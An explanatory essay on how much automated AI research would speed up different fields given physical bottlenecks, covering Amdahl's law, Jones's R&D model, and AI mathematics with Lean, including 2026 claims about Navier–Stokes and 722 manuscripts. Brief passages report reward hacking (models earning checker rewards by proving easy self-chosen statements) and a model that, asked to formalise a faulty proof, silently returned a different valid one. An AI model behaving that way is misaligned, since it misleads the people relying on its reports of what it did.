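# Which technologies would automated research speed up most, given each field's physical bottlenecks?

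## What limits the speed of research in a given field?

Automated research is research in which AI systems do most of the cognitive work, such as reading, forming hypotheses, designing experiments, writing code and analysing results. It would speed up some fields more than others, because thinking makes up more of the work in some fields than in others. Once a mathematician has finished a proof, someone only has to check its steps. A pharmacologist with a promising molecule still has to test it in cells, then in animals, then in people, and wait for a biological response each time. If thinking took almost no time, most of the delay in the mathematician's work would disappear, but perhaps much less of the delay in the pharmacologist's.

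A physical bottleneck is a step that must happen in the physical world and that limits the pace of research once the thinking can be done quickly. Examples are experiments, trials, fabrication runs, and building projects. Fields with few such steps have the most room for compression, which means shortening the calendar time between technological advances relative to the past. The amount of compression possible depends on how long each step takes and how many steps must be done in sequence.

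### The research loop

*When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (DeBardeleben, 2026) gives a simple sketch of scientific work, slightly condensed here. Researchers read what others have found, form a hypothesis, design a test, run it, analyse the result and validate it, which means settling what the evidence supports and how firmly. The steps form a loop, because researchers go back to the design after a failed experiment and may go back to the literature after a strange result.

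Reading, hypothesising, designing and analysing can mostly be done inside a computer, but fields differ in how they test ideas. A test in pure mathematics is itself a computation, while a test in chemistry or medicine usually requires physical work. Simulations can rule out many candidates beforehand, to the extent that past measurements have shown them to be reliable. When a result needs validating, a computer can rerun the statistics, but somebody has to repeat the experiment. Thinking and doing also can't be fully separated. DeBardeleben points out that experimenters make judgements while they work, such as whether an instrument is behaving normally or a specimen is representative.

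Checking a formal mathematical proof is at the fast end of the range of research tests. A proof assistant, such as Lean, is a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. *AXLE* (Xin, Schneidman and colleagues, 2026) reports how long a Lean service took to check 5,000 proofs of competition problems. The median check took about one second, and nine in ten finished within six. A stricter checker, which rechecks every declaration, took a median of 96 seconds on a separate set of requests and more than ten minutes on the slowest. Long research proofs would presumably take longer, but the scale is seconds and minutes.

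The other test is a mouse ageing study, *Extension of lifespan by epicatechin, halofuginone and mitoglitazone* (Strong, Nelson and colleagues, 2025), which reports on six drugs from the Interventions Testing Program of the US National Institute on Aging. The researchers had to wait for the mice to die. Among untreated mice, half of the males had died by 794 days and half of the females by 870, and a tenth of each sex lived to nearly three years. The mice belonged to the programme's 2021 cohort, and the paper came out in September 2025. The wait for the median male to die was about 65 million times as long as the median proof check. The final analysis is a standard comparison of survival curves, which a computer finishes in moments, so a cleverer analyst would have saved almost no time.

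### Latency and throughput

Latency is how long one test takes from start to result, no matter how many tests run at the same time. Throughput is how many tests a laboratory can run in a given period. People use "faster" to mean either one, which causes much confusion about automated research.

The Lean service shows the difference between throughput and the time a single check takes. When Xin and colleagues gave it one proof at a time on an eight-core machine, the median check took 0.96 seconds and throughput was 0.29 proofs a second. With eight proofs at a time, throughput rose sevenfold to 2.09 a second, while the median check still took about a second. Sixteen at a time added no throughput and raised the median time to 4.68 seconds. A second machine would have doubled throughput without shortening any single check.

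The mouse programme has the same structure. Three sites tested six drugs at once, with roughly 140 to 150 mice of each sex per drug. With more money, researchers could test sixty drugs in the same three or four years, but they could not find out in six months whether any one of them lengthens life.

How much a slow test delays research depends on whether the tests have to come in sequence. Suppose a test takes three years and a laboratory has thirty candidate drugs, none of which depends on results from the others. Testing them one at a time takes ninety years, but a laboratory with enough money to test all thirty at once finishes in three. If researchers instead need five generations of a drug, and can design each only after seeing how the last one failed, the work takes fifteen years no matter how many tests they can afford to run at once. In general, if *n* rounds must follow one another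 and each has latency *L*, the work takes at least *n* × *L*. Extra money mostly pays for more tests within each round. TidBITS's *Bandwidth and Latency* describes the same limit in computer networks, where several narrow links in parallel make a wide one, but no amount of money turns slow-responding links into a quick-responding one.

However, both *n* and *L* can be reduced. New methods can lower *L*. McCarty, in *Levers for Biological Progress*, writes that the routine work of cloning DNA and inserting it into cells takes up to a week, partly because scientists copy the DNA inside living bacteria. A method without organisms could save a day or two. Asimov Press' *The Magic of Fast Feedback Loops* notes that one-step methods of joining DNA have replaced multi-step ones over the past 15 years. Better reasoning can lower *n*, since a well-chosen experiment makes some later ones unnecessary.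 Higher throughput can also lower *n*, because a laboratory that tests a thousand variants at once may learn in one round what one that tests fewer at a time learns in five. Much of the disagreement about compression is over how far testing more variants per round can reduce the number of rounds, which is an open question in nearly every physical field.

### Kinds of physical bottleneck

Physical bottlenecks differ in how they respond to money.

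| Kind | Example | What extra money changes |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment | Human cells divide about once a day | More dishes side by side; the cells grow no faster |
| Clinical trial | Doctors wait to see how long cancer patients survive | Quicker recruitment at more hospitals; the wait for the outcome remains |
| Fabrication | A laboratory must make an alloy or chip before it can measure one | More samples at once; each still goes through its steps in order |
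| Capital construction | Physicists need a larger particle accelerator | Perhaps quicker building; no result comes before the machine works |
| Unique observation | Astronomers wait for a supernova | More instruments ready; the event comes no sooner |
| Institutional decision | A facility requires a safety review before an instrument runs | More reviewers; the rules may still set a minimum time |

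Institutional decisions aren't physical, but waiting for a committee can delay a test as much as waiting for a cell culture. People can choose to change how these decisions are made, but they can't do the same with a mouse's growth rate. Unique observations are the least flexible constraint. DeBardeleben notes that some, once missed, can't be recovered with any amount of funding.

### Marginal returns to intelligence

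Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote the best-known general discussion of these limits, *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He asks how fast the world would change once AI is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. He imagines millions of copies of such an AI, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed and able to direct laboratories through a computer. He rejects both the idea that these systems would transform everything within days and the idea that they would add very little.

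Amodei's framework borrows from economics the concept of marginal returns to a factor of production, meaning the extra output from a little more of that factor while everything else stays the same. An air force that has run out of planes, for example, gains little from more pilots. Amodei applies the concept to intelligence by asking how much being smarter helps with a given task, and over what period. He lists five factors that limit how much it helps.

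- The speed of the outside world: cells, animals and hardware run at their own pace, and many experiments have to build on earlier ones, so a large project may have a minimum duration that no intelligence can reduce.
- The need for data: particle physicists have plenty of theories and too little accelerator data to choose between them.
- Intrinsic complexity: in a chaotic system small errors grow exponentially, so even an enormous increase in computing power extends a forecast only slightly.
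- Constraints from humans: laws, the requirements on clinical trials, and people's unwillingness to change their habits.
- Physical laws: nothing travels faster than light, and erasing a bit of information takes a minimum of energy.

Amodei calls this list a guess, and its items overlap. He describes physical laws as a starker version of the speed of the outside world, and says that speed, data and complexity are all related in biology. In the terms used above, the speed of the outside world is a latency limit, while a need for data may be a throughput limit or may require a bigger instrument. Intrinsic complexity is a different kind of limit, because faster experiments wouldn't make a chaotic system predictable.

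He also separates the short run from the long run, and his optimism depends on this distinction. At first, other factors severely limit what intelligence can achieve. Later, intelligence makes it possible to get around many of them, for example by replacing an animal experiment with a cell culture or by making the trial system less bureaucratic. Only the physical laws remain absolute limits. Yet he is very sceptical that a century of biological progress could fit into one year, because experiments and hardware have a latency and researchers must repeat them some irreducible number of times. This is the *n* × *L* argument. For drugs he suggests rough values of about a year from end to end and "a few tries", which together fit comfortably inside a decade. Both values are guesses, and the result depends heavily on them, since four years per round and five rounds would give twenty years.

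McCarty's reply accepts much of the framework but argues that the essay covers laboratory tools too briefly. Many of biology's bottlenecks, he writes, are "biophysical, rather than computational". Nobody can reliably predict whether a plant gene will yield a working protein in a bacterium without trying it. He thinks biologists need quicker experiments and better measurements first, partly because AI models depend on the data. He disagrees with the essay more about how soon intelligence alone could start to loosen the limits than about what they are.

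### The scarcity inversion

DeBardeleben, who works at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, starts from a similar premise and asks what would run short. Suppose machines do nearly all computer-based scientific work better and more cheaply than people. Hypotheses, code and analyses become abundant, and four other things become scarce by comparison:

- selection, or deciding which questions and proposals deserve further effort;
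- physical access to experiments, measurements and observations;
- validation, or establishing which claims the evidence supports;
- institutional choice, or deciding whether a claim justifies action and who answers for the decision.

He calls this change the scarcity inversion.

DeBardeleben imagines a search for a material that can survive an extreme environment. AI agents propose ten thousand compositions, and simulations cut these to forty. The programme picks six to synthesise, but the instrument schedule has room for only two. If the agents had proposed ten million compositions, the programme would still measure two, though probably better ones. Something like this already happens with Google's Co-Scientist, in which AI agents debate and rank biomedical hypotheses. According to DeBardeleben, human experts chose which of its proposals received laboratory time.

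He raises the objection that selection and validation are largely reasoning, so agents capable enough to make hypotheses easy to generate should make selection and validation easy too. He replies that a limit remains wherever a task depends on something that inference cannot supply, such as a measurement nobody has made, or authority and public legitimacy, which have to come from an institution.

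This seems right about physical access and institutional choice, but less so about selection and validation. The programme has to choose six compositions out of forty only because it can't synthesize them all. Validation is also limited by physical access when it requires a new measurement, but better reasoning should help a great deal when it requires a careful reading of existing data. In the long run, the four scarcities look more like two: physical access and the authority to act. This does not yet apply to today's systems. DeBardeleben cites a test in which automated ranking of hypotheses was still far from reliable.

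Other recent papers also disagree about whether judgement remains scarce. *AI-Augmented Science and the New Institutional Scarcities* (2026) argues that it is still hard to produce, and that only unverified output resembling competent judgement has become easy to produce. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026) describes evaluation as moving from scarce to abundant, but grants that accountability can remain scarce. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) argues that disciplines may accelerate at different rates, depending on how well they can remove their validation bottlenecks, with formal and theoretical fields gaining more at first.

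### What counts as arrival

Which technology comes first depends on what counts as arrival. From here on, arrival means the first working demonstration of a technology. Regulatory approval and wide use come later, and the gaps between these events vary enormously.

Amodei cites nuclear power and supersonic flight as decades-old technologies that work well but have had less effect because of "regulations or misplaced fears." Cost surely played a part too. He thinks medicine is different, because drugs generally do reach patients once developers get them through the cumbersome approval process. The long delay in medicine is between demonstration and approval, and it can shrink when a treatment works very well. The mRNA vaccines against COVID, for example, won approval in nine months.

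The speed of research also depends on what it has to demonstrate. In the mouse study, halofuginone lengthened the median life of males by about 9 per cent but did not lengthen that of females. Showing the same effect in people would take far longer because people live far longer, and only then would there be a product to approve. Amodei thinks that AI-driven biology might double the human lifespan within five to ten years, but he concedes in a footnote that nobody may know by then whether it has succeeded.

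## How much faster does a field go when only its thinking is automated?

Suppose a research project takes ten years, five of them for thinking and five for waiting on experiments. If AI cut the thinking time to nothing, the project would still take five years, so it would go only twice as fast. This is Amdahl's law, which dates from 1967 and comes from computer science, where it limits how far extra processors can speed up a program when some steps have to run one after another. In calendar time it reads:

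new time = old time × [(1 − *p*)/*s* + *p*]

Here *p* is the share of time spent on physical steps, and *s* is the speed-up of everything else. The table below uses *s* = 100, which is about the figure that *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (2025) gives as a plausible upper bound for cognitive research tasks. The values of *p* are illustrations, not measurements of any field.

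| Physical share of the time (*p*) | A ten-year project now takes | Speed-up with *s* = 100 | Speed-up if thinking took no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 3.6 months | 34× | 50× |
| 0.5 | 5.05 years | 1.98× | 2× |
| 0.8 | 8.02 years | 1.247× | 1.25× |

When *p* is 0.02, raising *s* from 10 to 100 increases the speed-up from 8.5× to 34×. When *p* is 0.8, an AI that thinks ten times as fast as people already gives a speed-up of 1.22×, and the limit is 1.25× however fast the AI thinks. So in a field where most of the time is spent waiting, a fairly modest AI would provide nearly all the speed-up possible from faster thinking alone.

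In *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, Duraisamy (2025) applies the law to scientific progress with an example in which AI speeds up 40 per cent of the work by a factor of 90. The work as a whole then goes about 65 per cent faster and takes about 40 per cent less time. He calls the analysis simplistic because it assumes that the bottlenecks stay the same.

That assumption matters a lot, because better reasoning can also reduce the number of rounds of experiments. If it halved the rounds in the project with eight years of physical work, the project would take about four years. That is a speed-up of 2.5×, twice the speed-up from infinitely fast thinking with the original number of rounds.

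*p* is the share of a project's duration during which a physical step is holding everything up. A survey of how researchers spend their working hours could easily give the wrong value, because some of that work happens while a physical step is already under way. If a biologist writes up her last result while the next batch of cells grows, automating the writing saves no calendar time.

### Jones's model

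Amdahl's law treats a project as a fixed sequence of steps, but when thinking becomes cheap, a laboratory can spend the savings on something else. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2025) calculates how much faster a laboratory could then go on the same budget.

Jones treats research as a set of tasks that all serve some outcome, such as survival from a particular cancer. People do some of the tasks, and machines, which include centrifuges and telescopes as well as AI, do the rest. The automation share, γ, is the fraction of tasks that machines can perform. Machine productivity, *M*, is how much machines get done, on average, on their tasks. A laboratory gives a task to a machine only if the machine gets more done per dollar than a person would.

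The remaining quantity, the bottleneck parameter θ, measures how much weak tasks hold back strong ones. It determines which kind of average is used to combine the tasks' outputs. Suppose two equally important tasks each start with an output of 1, and AI raises one of them to 100. The ordinary average (θ = 1) rises to 50.5, the geometric mean (θ = 0) to 10, and the harmonic mean (θ = −1) to only 1.98. As θ falls towards minus infinity, the average approaches the smaller of the two outputs, which is still 1. In *AI in Research & Development*, a talk at the San Francisco Federal Reserve, Jones (2026) noted that even if one output were infinite, the harmonic mean would be only 2.

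In symbols, the rate of progress is

ζ × *Z*^φ × [∫ *r*(*j*)^θ d*j*]^(1/θ), with θ below zero.

Here *r*(*j*) is how much work the laboratory does on task *j*, and the part in square brackets, raised to the power 1/θ, is the average over all tasks. *Z* is the current level of the outcome. The exponent φ determines whether progress gets easier or harder as *Z* rises, and ζ is a constant. Jones assumes that the laboratory has a fixed budget, faces fixed prices for people and machines, and divides its money to make progress as fast as possible.

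### What infinitely good AI would achieve

For most of his examples, Jones sets θ at −1 and assumes that machines account for a third of research spending, because labour's share is about two thirds in American and OECD statistics. He then assumes that AI becomes infinitely productive at the tasks it performs. In this limit, his results depend on only one other number, *q*, the share of today's budget that goes to tasks the AI doesn't do. With θ = −1, the rate of progress rises by a factor of (1/*q*)².

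The column for θ = −1 shows Jones's own figures. The other columns come from his formula, whose exponent, 1 − 1/θ, equals 2 only when θ = −1.

| Tasks the AI does infinitely well | *q* | θ = −½ | θ = −1 | θ = −2 | θ → −∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of what machines do now | 5/6 | 1.7× | 1.44× | 1.3× | 1.2× |
| Everything machines do now | 2/3 | 3.4× | 2.25× | 1.8× | 1.5× |
| The same, plus 25% of human tasks | 1/2 | 8× | 4× | 2.8× | 2× |
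| The same, plus 90% of human tasks | 1/15 | 3,375× | 225× | 58× | 15× |

Jones includes the 1.44× case because much non-labour spending goes on buildings, materials and instruments, which AI can't replace. If even that acceleration carried through to the whole economy, productivity growth would rise from 1.8 to 2.6 per cent a year, and after 150 years people would be about 50 times as rich as today. However, Jones expects bottlenecks in the wider economy to limit the gain again.

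The same discount ought to apply to the figure of 225×, and Jones grants that such multiples would be even harder to reach if telescopes and centrifuges stayed as they are. If AI took over 90 per cent of human tasks but only half of what machines do now, the remaining instruments and materials would use a sixth of the budget. In Jones's formula, *q* would then be 7/30 instead of 1/15, and the multiple would drop from 225× to about 18×.

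Jones also looks at automation without any improvement in the machines. In his example, machines start with half of the tasks and then take over the rest at their current average productivity, which makes progress 2.25 times as fast. The gain is limited because his numbers imply that machines get only about four times as much done per dollar as people. If they got only as much done per dollar as people, automating the remaining tasks would add nothing.

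Jones then asks what it would take to make AI transformative, meaning that it raises the pace of change about as much as the industrial revolution did, which he takes to be tenfold. With θ = −1, no level of machine productivity is enough until AI has taken over about half of the tasks people now do. Beyond that point, the required productivity falls quickly, from about 100 times today's level when AI does 60 per cent of the tasks to about 10 times at 80 per cent. Jones concludes that Amodei's millions of fast, tireless geniuses would not bring about a tenfold acceleration if more than half of human research tasks can't be done *in silico*, meaning entirely inside a computer.

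### Money can move, but waiting time can't

Amdahl's law with infinitely fast thinking gives a speed-up of 1/*p*, while Jones's formula with θ = −1 gives (1/*q*)². Here *p* is a share of time and *q* is a share of money, but that difference doesn't explain the square.

If AI does everything machines do now plus a quarter of the human tasks, the remaining tasks account for half of today's spending. Even if the laboratory spent the same amount on those tasks as before, its progress, measured as a harmonic average, would double, because the automated half would no longer limit it. This doubling is Amdahl's law, which Jones notes is itself a harmonic average of the speeds of a system's parts. The laboratory also moves the freed half of its budget to the remaining tasks, which doubles the work done on them and doubles progress again, giving Jones's figure of 4×.

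With 90 per cent of human tasks automated, the same reasoning gives a factor of 15 × 15 = 225. One of the two factors of 15 depends on the laboratory being able to spend fifteen times as much on the remaining tasks and get fifteen times as much out of them.

More money can sometimes speed up the remaining task. Fifteen times the money could hire roughly fifteen times the technicians to prepare samples, but if the task is waiting for mice to grow old, it would buy more mice without making them age any faster. Jones's model includes throughput but not latency, which is probably its biggest gap for estimating how much research time can be compressed.

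In the column where θ goes to minus infinity, his formula gives the same numbers as Amdahl's law with spending shares in place of time shares. All tasks must advance at the same rate, so having more hypotheses doesn't help by itself, and the laboratory gains only by reallocating its spending. The column is a useful conservative reading of the model, but it isn't a forecast of calendar time.

### How strong are the bottlenecks?

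The value of θ hardly matters if AI does little of the research. Depending on θ, the multiple ranges from 1.2× to 1.7× in the top row of the table and from 15× to 3,375× in the bottom row. Anyone who expects AI to take over most research tasks therefore needs a good estimate of θ, but the available evidence is limited.

The main source is a 2019 study by Jones and Mohammad Ahmadpoor. They fitted a production function like the one above to hundreds of scientific and technological fields, and used the variation in inputs to estimate θ in each. Their estimates were below zero in every field, with a median of about −1. However, the inputs that varied were people, not machines. Jones mentions this in a footnote and says that the same analytic principles apply. Perhaps they do, but how far one researcher can make up for another seems a poor guide to how far abundant hypotheses can make up for scarce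 experiments.

Jones also makes two informal arguments. The first is that a rocket with a thousand good parts and no engine doesn't fly, which means that θ is zero or lower. The second is that progress hasn't exploded in fields where machines have already vastly improved some research tasks. Economists spend much of their time on statistical analysis, and a computer now does in a minute or less a calculation that would take a person a lifetime by hand, yet economics doesn't seem to have advanced ten times as fast since. AlphaFold, the Nobel-winning AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, was a huge advance on one task, but most of the steps in designing a drug still come after the shape is known.

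These examples make a high θ hard to believe, but they are weaker evidence that it is −1 rather than, say, −½. Jones admitted in the talk that nobody quite knows how to measure the rate of progress in economics. A low θ also isn't the only possible explanation. Ideas may have been getting harder to find over the same decades, in which case statistical software could have helped a great deal while the overall pace stayed flat.

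### How to measure a field

Jones proposes to estimate the model's quantities separately for each field. He thinks a superintelligence could speed up progress enormously in pure mathematics or software design, where nearly all the tasks are cognitive, but that the gain might be modest in drug development or particle physics. To replace these impressions with estimates, researchers would first have to choose an outcome and list the tasks that lead to it. For each task, they would then compare how many correct results a dollar buys from an AI and from a person. The automation share is the fraction of tasks on which the AI produces more correct results per dollar.

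His example is PaperBench, a 2025 test in which AI systems tried to replicate 20 machine-learning papers. PaperBench divided the work into 8,316 separately gradable pieces, and the best system scored 21 per cent. That score is surely out of date, but the method would work just as well with newer systems. Experimenters could estimate θ by varying how much work goes into each task and observing how the final result changes.

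Ordinary benchmarks are a poor substitute because they simply average right and wrong answers, as if θ were 1. An AI that gets 98 per cent on a mathematics test has done very well, but in a research project the 2 per cent of mistakes may ruin the rest of the work. Jones points out that laboratories would respond by adding checks, which are new tasks for somebody to do. AI systems that could reliably check their own work might raise the automation share more than another gain in raw ability would.

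How much of a field's work is automated depends heavily on how broadly one defines the outcome. AlphaFold already does most of the work of finding a protein's structure, but it covers only one of many tasks in developing a cancer drug and a still smaller part of extending human life. The count of tasks is also somewhat arbitrary. Splitting coding into fifty tasks while counting "run the trial" as one would make drug development look almost fully automated. Jones's integral gives every task equal weight, so the list has to reflect how much each task contributes, and PaperBench doesn't settle how to draw up such a list for a wet laboratory.

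### What the model holds fixed

Jones's multiples measure progress per dollar at a fixed budget. If research became four times as productive, governments and companies would probably want to spend more on it, and in his model progress rises in proportion to spending. In this respect, his figures understate how much a field's total pace would increase.

Assuming fixed prices mostly makes the model overstate the speedup. Jones defends the assumption by noting that research is only about 3 per cent of the economy, and for a single laboratory it is clearly reasonable. But if every laboratory in a field automates its thinking at once and spends the savings on experiments, they will all bid for the same technicians, instruments and trial patients. Prices will rise, and the savings will buy less than the model implies. Huiyu Li, an economist at the San Francisco Federal Reserve, made a related point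 in discussion with Jones, that as machines improve, a growing share of the income goes to whoever supplies the bottleneck. In the longer run, AI might make laboratory equipment cheaper to build, and the model would then understate the speedup.

The fixed list of tasks could bias the answer in either direction. AI might find a way to skip a task, such as an animal study, and a model that only lets machines do the existing tasks better or more cheaply would leave this out. But new tools also create new tasks. Jones cites the economist Bronwyn Hall, who observed that computing transformed particle physics while people's share of the important tasks remained high. It's hard to say which effect is larger. With modest improvements in AI, the added tasks may well matter more, while someone who expects superintelligence has more reason to think the skipped tasks will.

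The multiples also describe only the initial jump. Further progress may get harder as the outcome improves. Jones cites evidence that this happens with economic growth and with Moore's law, the long-running increase in the number of transistors on a chip. For outcomes like these, a burst of AI capability would raise the growth rate more at first than later.

Jones's assumption that matters most for calendar time is measuring progress per dollar, which makes the figures too high wherever experiments have to follow one another. Similar models of AI research have had the same problem. Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* adds a parameter that Jones's model lacks, "bounded parallelizability", because doing more research at once isn't a perfect substitute for doing it in sequence.

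Amdahl's law understates the possible gain if it is read as a limit on a whole field. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) contrasts it with Gustafson's law, under which extra capacity goes into solving more problems in the same time instead of solving one problem sooner. If developing a drug takes ten years, six of which are unavoidable waiting, AI can make any one drug arrive at most 1.7 times as fast. But with enough independent candidates, the field might develop dozens of times as many drugs per dollar. Amdahl's figure is the better guide to when a technology will arrive, while Jones's is more useful for estimating how many demonstrations follow once the first wait is over.

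## Why did mathematics speed up first, and what still slows it?

Mathematicians rarely need a laboratory, so *p*, the physical share of a project's time, is close to zero in their field. That can't be the whole reason mathematics sped up before other fields, because philosophers rarely need a laboratory either. Unlike philosophers, mathematicians also have an easy and nearly conclusive way to test whether an answer is right, using proof assistants such as Lean.

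### How a proof assistant works

A mathematician who uses Lean writes a theorem's statement and its proof in a language where every expression has exactly one meaning. A small program, the kernel, checks that each step follows from the rules of logic, a handful of axioms, or theorems it has already accepted.

People rarely write out every step of a proof. They give Lean short commands and larger programs fill in the details, or an AI model writes the whole proof. Neither the programs nor the model has to be reliable, because the kernel checks whatever they produce. Users have to trust only the kernel, which is small enough for specialists to inspect closely. Users should also check that the proof adds no axioms of its own and never uses the keyword "sorry", which makes Lean accept a step without proof.

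Most proofs rely on a shared library, Mathlib, to which mathematicians around the world contribute definitions and theorems. If the library doesn't cover a subject, someone has to write its definitions before anyone can state a theorem about it. Formalisation, the translation of ordinary mathematics into the formal language, is laborious for people because papers skip steps that experts find obvious and leave readers to work out some meanings from context.

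The kernel checks a proof only against the statement in the file. Suppose a student wants to prove that there is no largest natural number and writes this:

```
theorem no_largest_number (n : Nat) : ∃ m : Nat, m ≥ n :=
  ⟨n, Nat.le_refl n⟩
```

The first line states that for every natural number *n* there is a natural number *m* with *m* ≥ *n*. The second line proves this by choosing *m* = *n* and citing the fact that every number is less than or equal to itself. Lean accepts the proof because it is valid for that statement, and the kernel doesn't check whether the theorem's name fits. But the student hasn't shown that a larger number always exists, which would require stating *m* > *n* and choosing something like *m* = *n* + 1.

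This slip is easy to spot, but a research-level statement may depend on hundreds of definitions, and a mistake in any of them could make the theorem easier to prove than the real problem. Even Lean's basic conventions can mislead a newcomer. For example, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0.

### What automatic checking does for an AI

Automatic checking makes it worthwhile to generate many proofs even if most are wrong. If one attempt in a thousand is right, a human referee would have to read hundreds of wrong ones to find it. Xin and colleagues measured a median checking time of about a second for competition problems. At that rate, one machine could check all thousand attempts in about 17 minutes.

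A checker can also help train a model. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, and training strengthens whatever led to a reward. With a proof assistant, the reward can depend on whether the proof passes, so nobody has to grade it. The reward has to be exact because trained systems often find ways to earn it without doing what their designers wanted. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 anecdotes from AI researchers, several of which illustrate this. A kernel rules out nearly all such tricks inside a proof, but it doesn't prevent tricks in the choice of statement, so a model that wrote its own formal statements could earn rewards for proving easy ones like the student's.

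Some early successes needed no proof assistant, because a simpler program could score each answer. In Google DeepMind's FunSearch, a language model wrote programs and an evaluator ran and scored them. DeBardeleben recounts that FunSearch made the largest improvement in 20 years to a lower bound for the cap set problem, which is to find the largest number of points one can choose in a certain kind of grid with no three in a line. AlphaEvolve, a later system, used a similar loop to find a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous best was 49, using a method Volker Strassen had published 56 years earlier.

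DeepMind's AlphaProof worked in Lean. Together with a geometry system, it solved four of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a silver-medal result. A year later, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025), an OpenAI model solved five of that year's six problems in ordinary language and without tools, and former medallists graded its answers. So a model can reason well about mathematics without a formal checker. The checker may matter more for deciding which of a model's proofs to believe.

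### From benchmarks to open problems

FrontierMath, from the research organisation Epoch AI, is a set of difficult problems whose answers a computer can check. The best system scored about 5 per cent on its hardest tier in July 2025. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent in September 2026. The scores aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch had corrected the problems in between and cut the tier from 50 to 43. Faulty problems may have lowered the earlier systems' scores, but they could hardly explain most of the gap.

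Claims about open problems are harder to judge than benchmark results because open problems have no known answers to check against. In October 2025 an OpenAI vice-president announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. The model had found existing solutions, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*. OpenAI tried ten research-level problems from the First Proof challenge in February 2026, and conceded in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness was hard to establish without expert review.

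Stronger results followed within months. In May 2026 an unreleased model disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* then presented solutions to, or substantial progress on, ten long-standing problems. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes the company's estimate that finding all ten solutions cost roughly $2,000 in tokens. People still prepared the manuscripts, with the model's help.

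The degree–diameter problem gives some idea of the pace without relying on the laboratories' own announcements. The problem is to find the largest number of nodes a network can have if each node has at most *d* links and no two nodes are more than *k* links apart. A computer can check any proposed network exactly. DeBardeleben counts 192 record replacements in the community's table from the start of 2026 to 7 October, across 80 of its 126 combinations of *d* and *k*. Those 80 combinations averaged 2.4 replacements each, so many of the new records lasted less than a year. He warns that the historical log is incomplete and that the count doesn't establish that AI caused the increase.

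### The Navier–Stokes proof and the 722 manuscripts

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The problem it addresses is one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) claims that a fluid that starts at rest and is driven by a smooth force can develop a singularity in finite time, meaning its smooth motion breaks down, even though its energy stays finite. Clay poses the problem in four versions, and OpenAI claims to have proved the two that would disprove that smooth solutions always exist.

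The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that OpenAI had its model work on all six Clay problems still open, eventually running as many as 10,000 agents at once. The agents worked for about 88 hours, and the Lean verification took another 17. The Navier–Stokes part cost millions of dollars in computing. Two mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, had spent nearly a year on closely related problems, and a dispute over credit and training data followed.

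A month later OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, which it had given about 4,000 problems. The manuscripts form 372 families of related results, or roughly one for every eleven problems, although a family isn't the same as a solved problem. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, but this figure seems to leave out failed attempts. If every attempt took three hours, successful or not, each family would have taken about 32 hours, which is still very little for a research result.

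Most of the results came from one fixed procedure, but Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* lists exceptions, including a result on the Riemann zeta function and a proof of the Hodge conjecture for one class of geometric objects. These exceptions shouldn't count as examples of what can be done in three hours. OpenAI also said that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Andrew Sutherland of MIT advises treating that claim as unverified until others can use the model and replicate the results. OpenAI hasn't published the prompts or the computing time for each problem, although its own advisory group had recommended disclosing such details.

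### What reviewers found

Within a day OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts and revised fourteen others. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error invalidated an argument in one of the three and a construction that the other two depended on. Reviewers had barely started, so three in 722 can't yet be treated as the error rate. Only about 42 per cent of the main results had a Lean formalisation, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*.

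The Navier–Stokes proof came with a Lean version, but it doesn't match the written proof. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares the two. One lemma in the written proof bounds the first *m* derivatives of a solution using *m* + 4 derivatives of the input. The closest theorem in the Lean code requires *m* + 5, so it is weaker. For a bound involving the fluid's pressure, the Lean code has a different inequality, proved by a different argument.

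A simpler experiment in the same paper shows how this can happen. The team gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* ≥ −1. The proof wrongly factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which is negative between −1 and 1. When told to write this argument in Lean, the chatbot instead returned a valid proof that used the correct factors, so the theorem passed Lean's check even though the original argument was wrong.

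Bastounis and colleagues also argue that resolving the ambiguities of mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, the standard example of a problem no program can solve. Their argument concerns the worst possible texts, so it is weak evidence of how often an AI mistranslates an ordinary paper. The mismatches in the Navier–Stokes code are better evidence, though the team does not claim that the written proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution to the problem, and OpenAI suggests its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

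So the theorem is very probably true. That is enough for someone who only wants to know whether the equations can break down, but a mathematician who wants to reuse a lemma from the paper still has to check that lemma by hand.

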